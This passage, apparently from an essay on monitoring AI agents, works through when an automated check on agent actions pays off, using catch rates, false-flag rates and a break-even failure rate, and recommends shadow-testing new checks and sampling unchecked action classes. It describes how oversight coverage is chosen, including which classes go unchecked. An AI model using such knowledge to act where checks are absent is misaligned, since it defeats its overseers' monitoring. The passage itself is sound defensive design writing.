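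A better check can also justify a change, as it did with nudity on Facebook. Suppose a check catches 40% of failures and wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable actions. If a new model catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.16%, the break-even rate in the running example falls from 0.15% to 0.06%. A class with a failure rate of 0.1% would then be worth checking, though it wasn't before. Meta says it switches to a new model only after the model has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. Before switching, a team can similarly run the new check without letting it block anything and read what it would have blocked.

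Better agents have the opposite effect, so a team that switches models should estimate the failure rate again. It should also keep reviewing a small random sample of any class it has stopped checking, or it may not notice if failures become common again.
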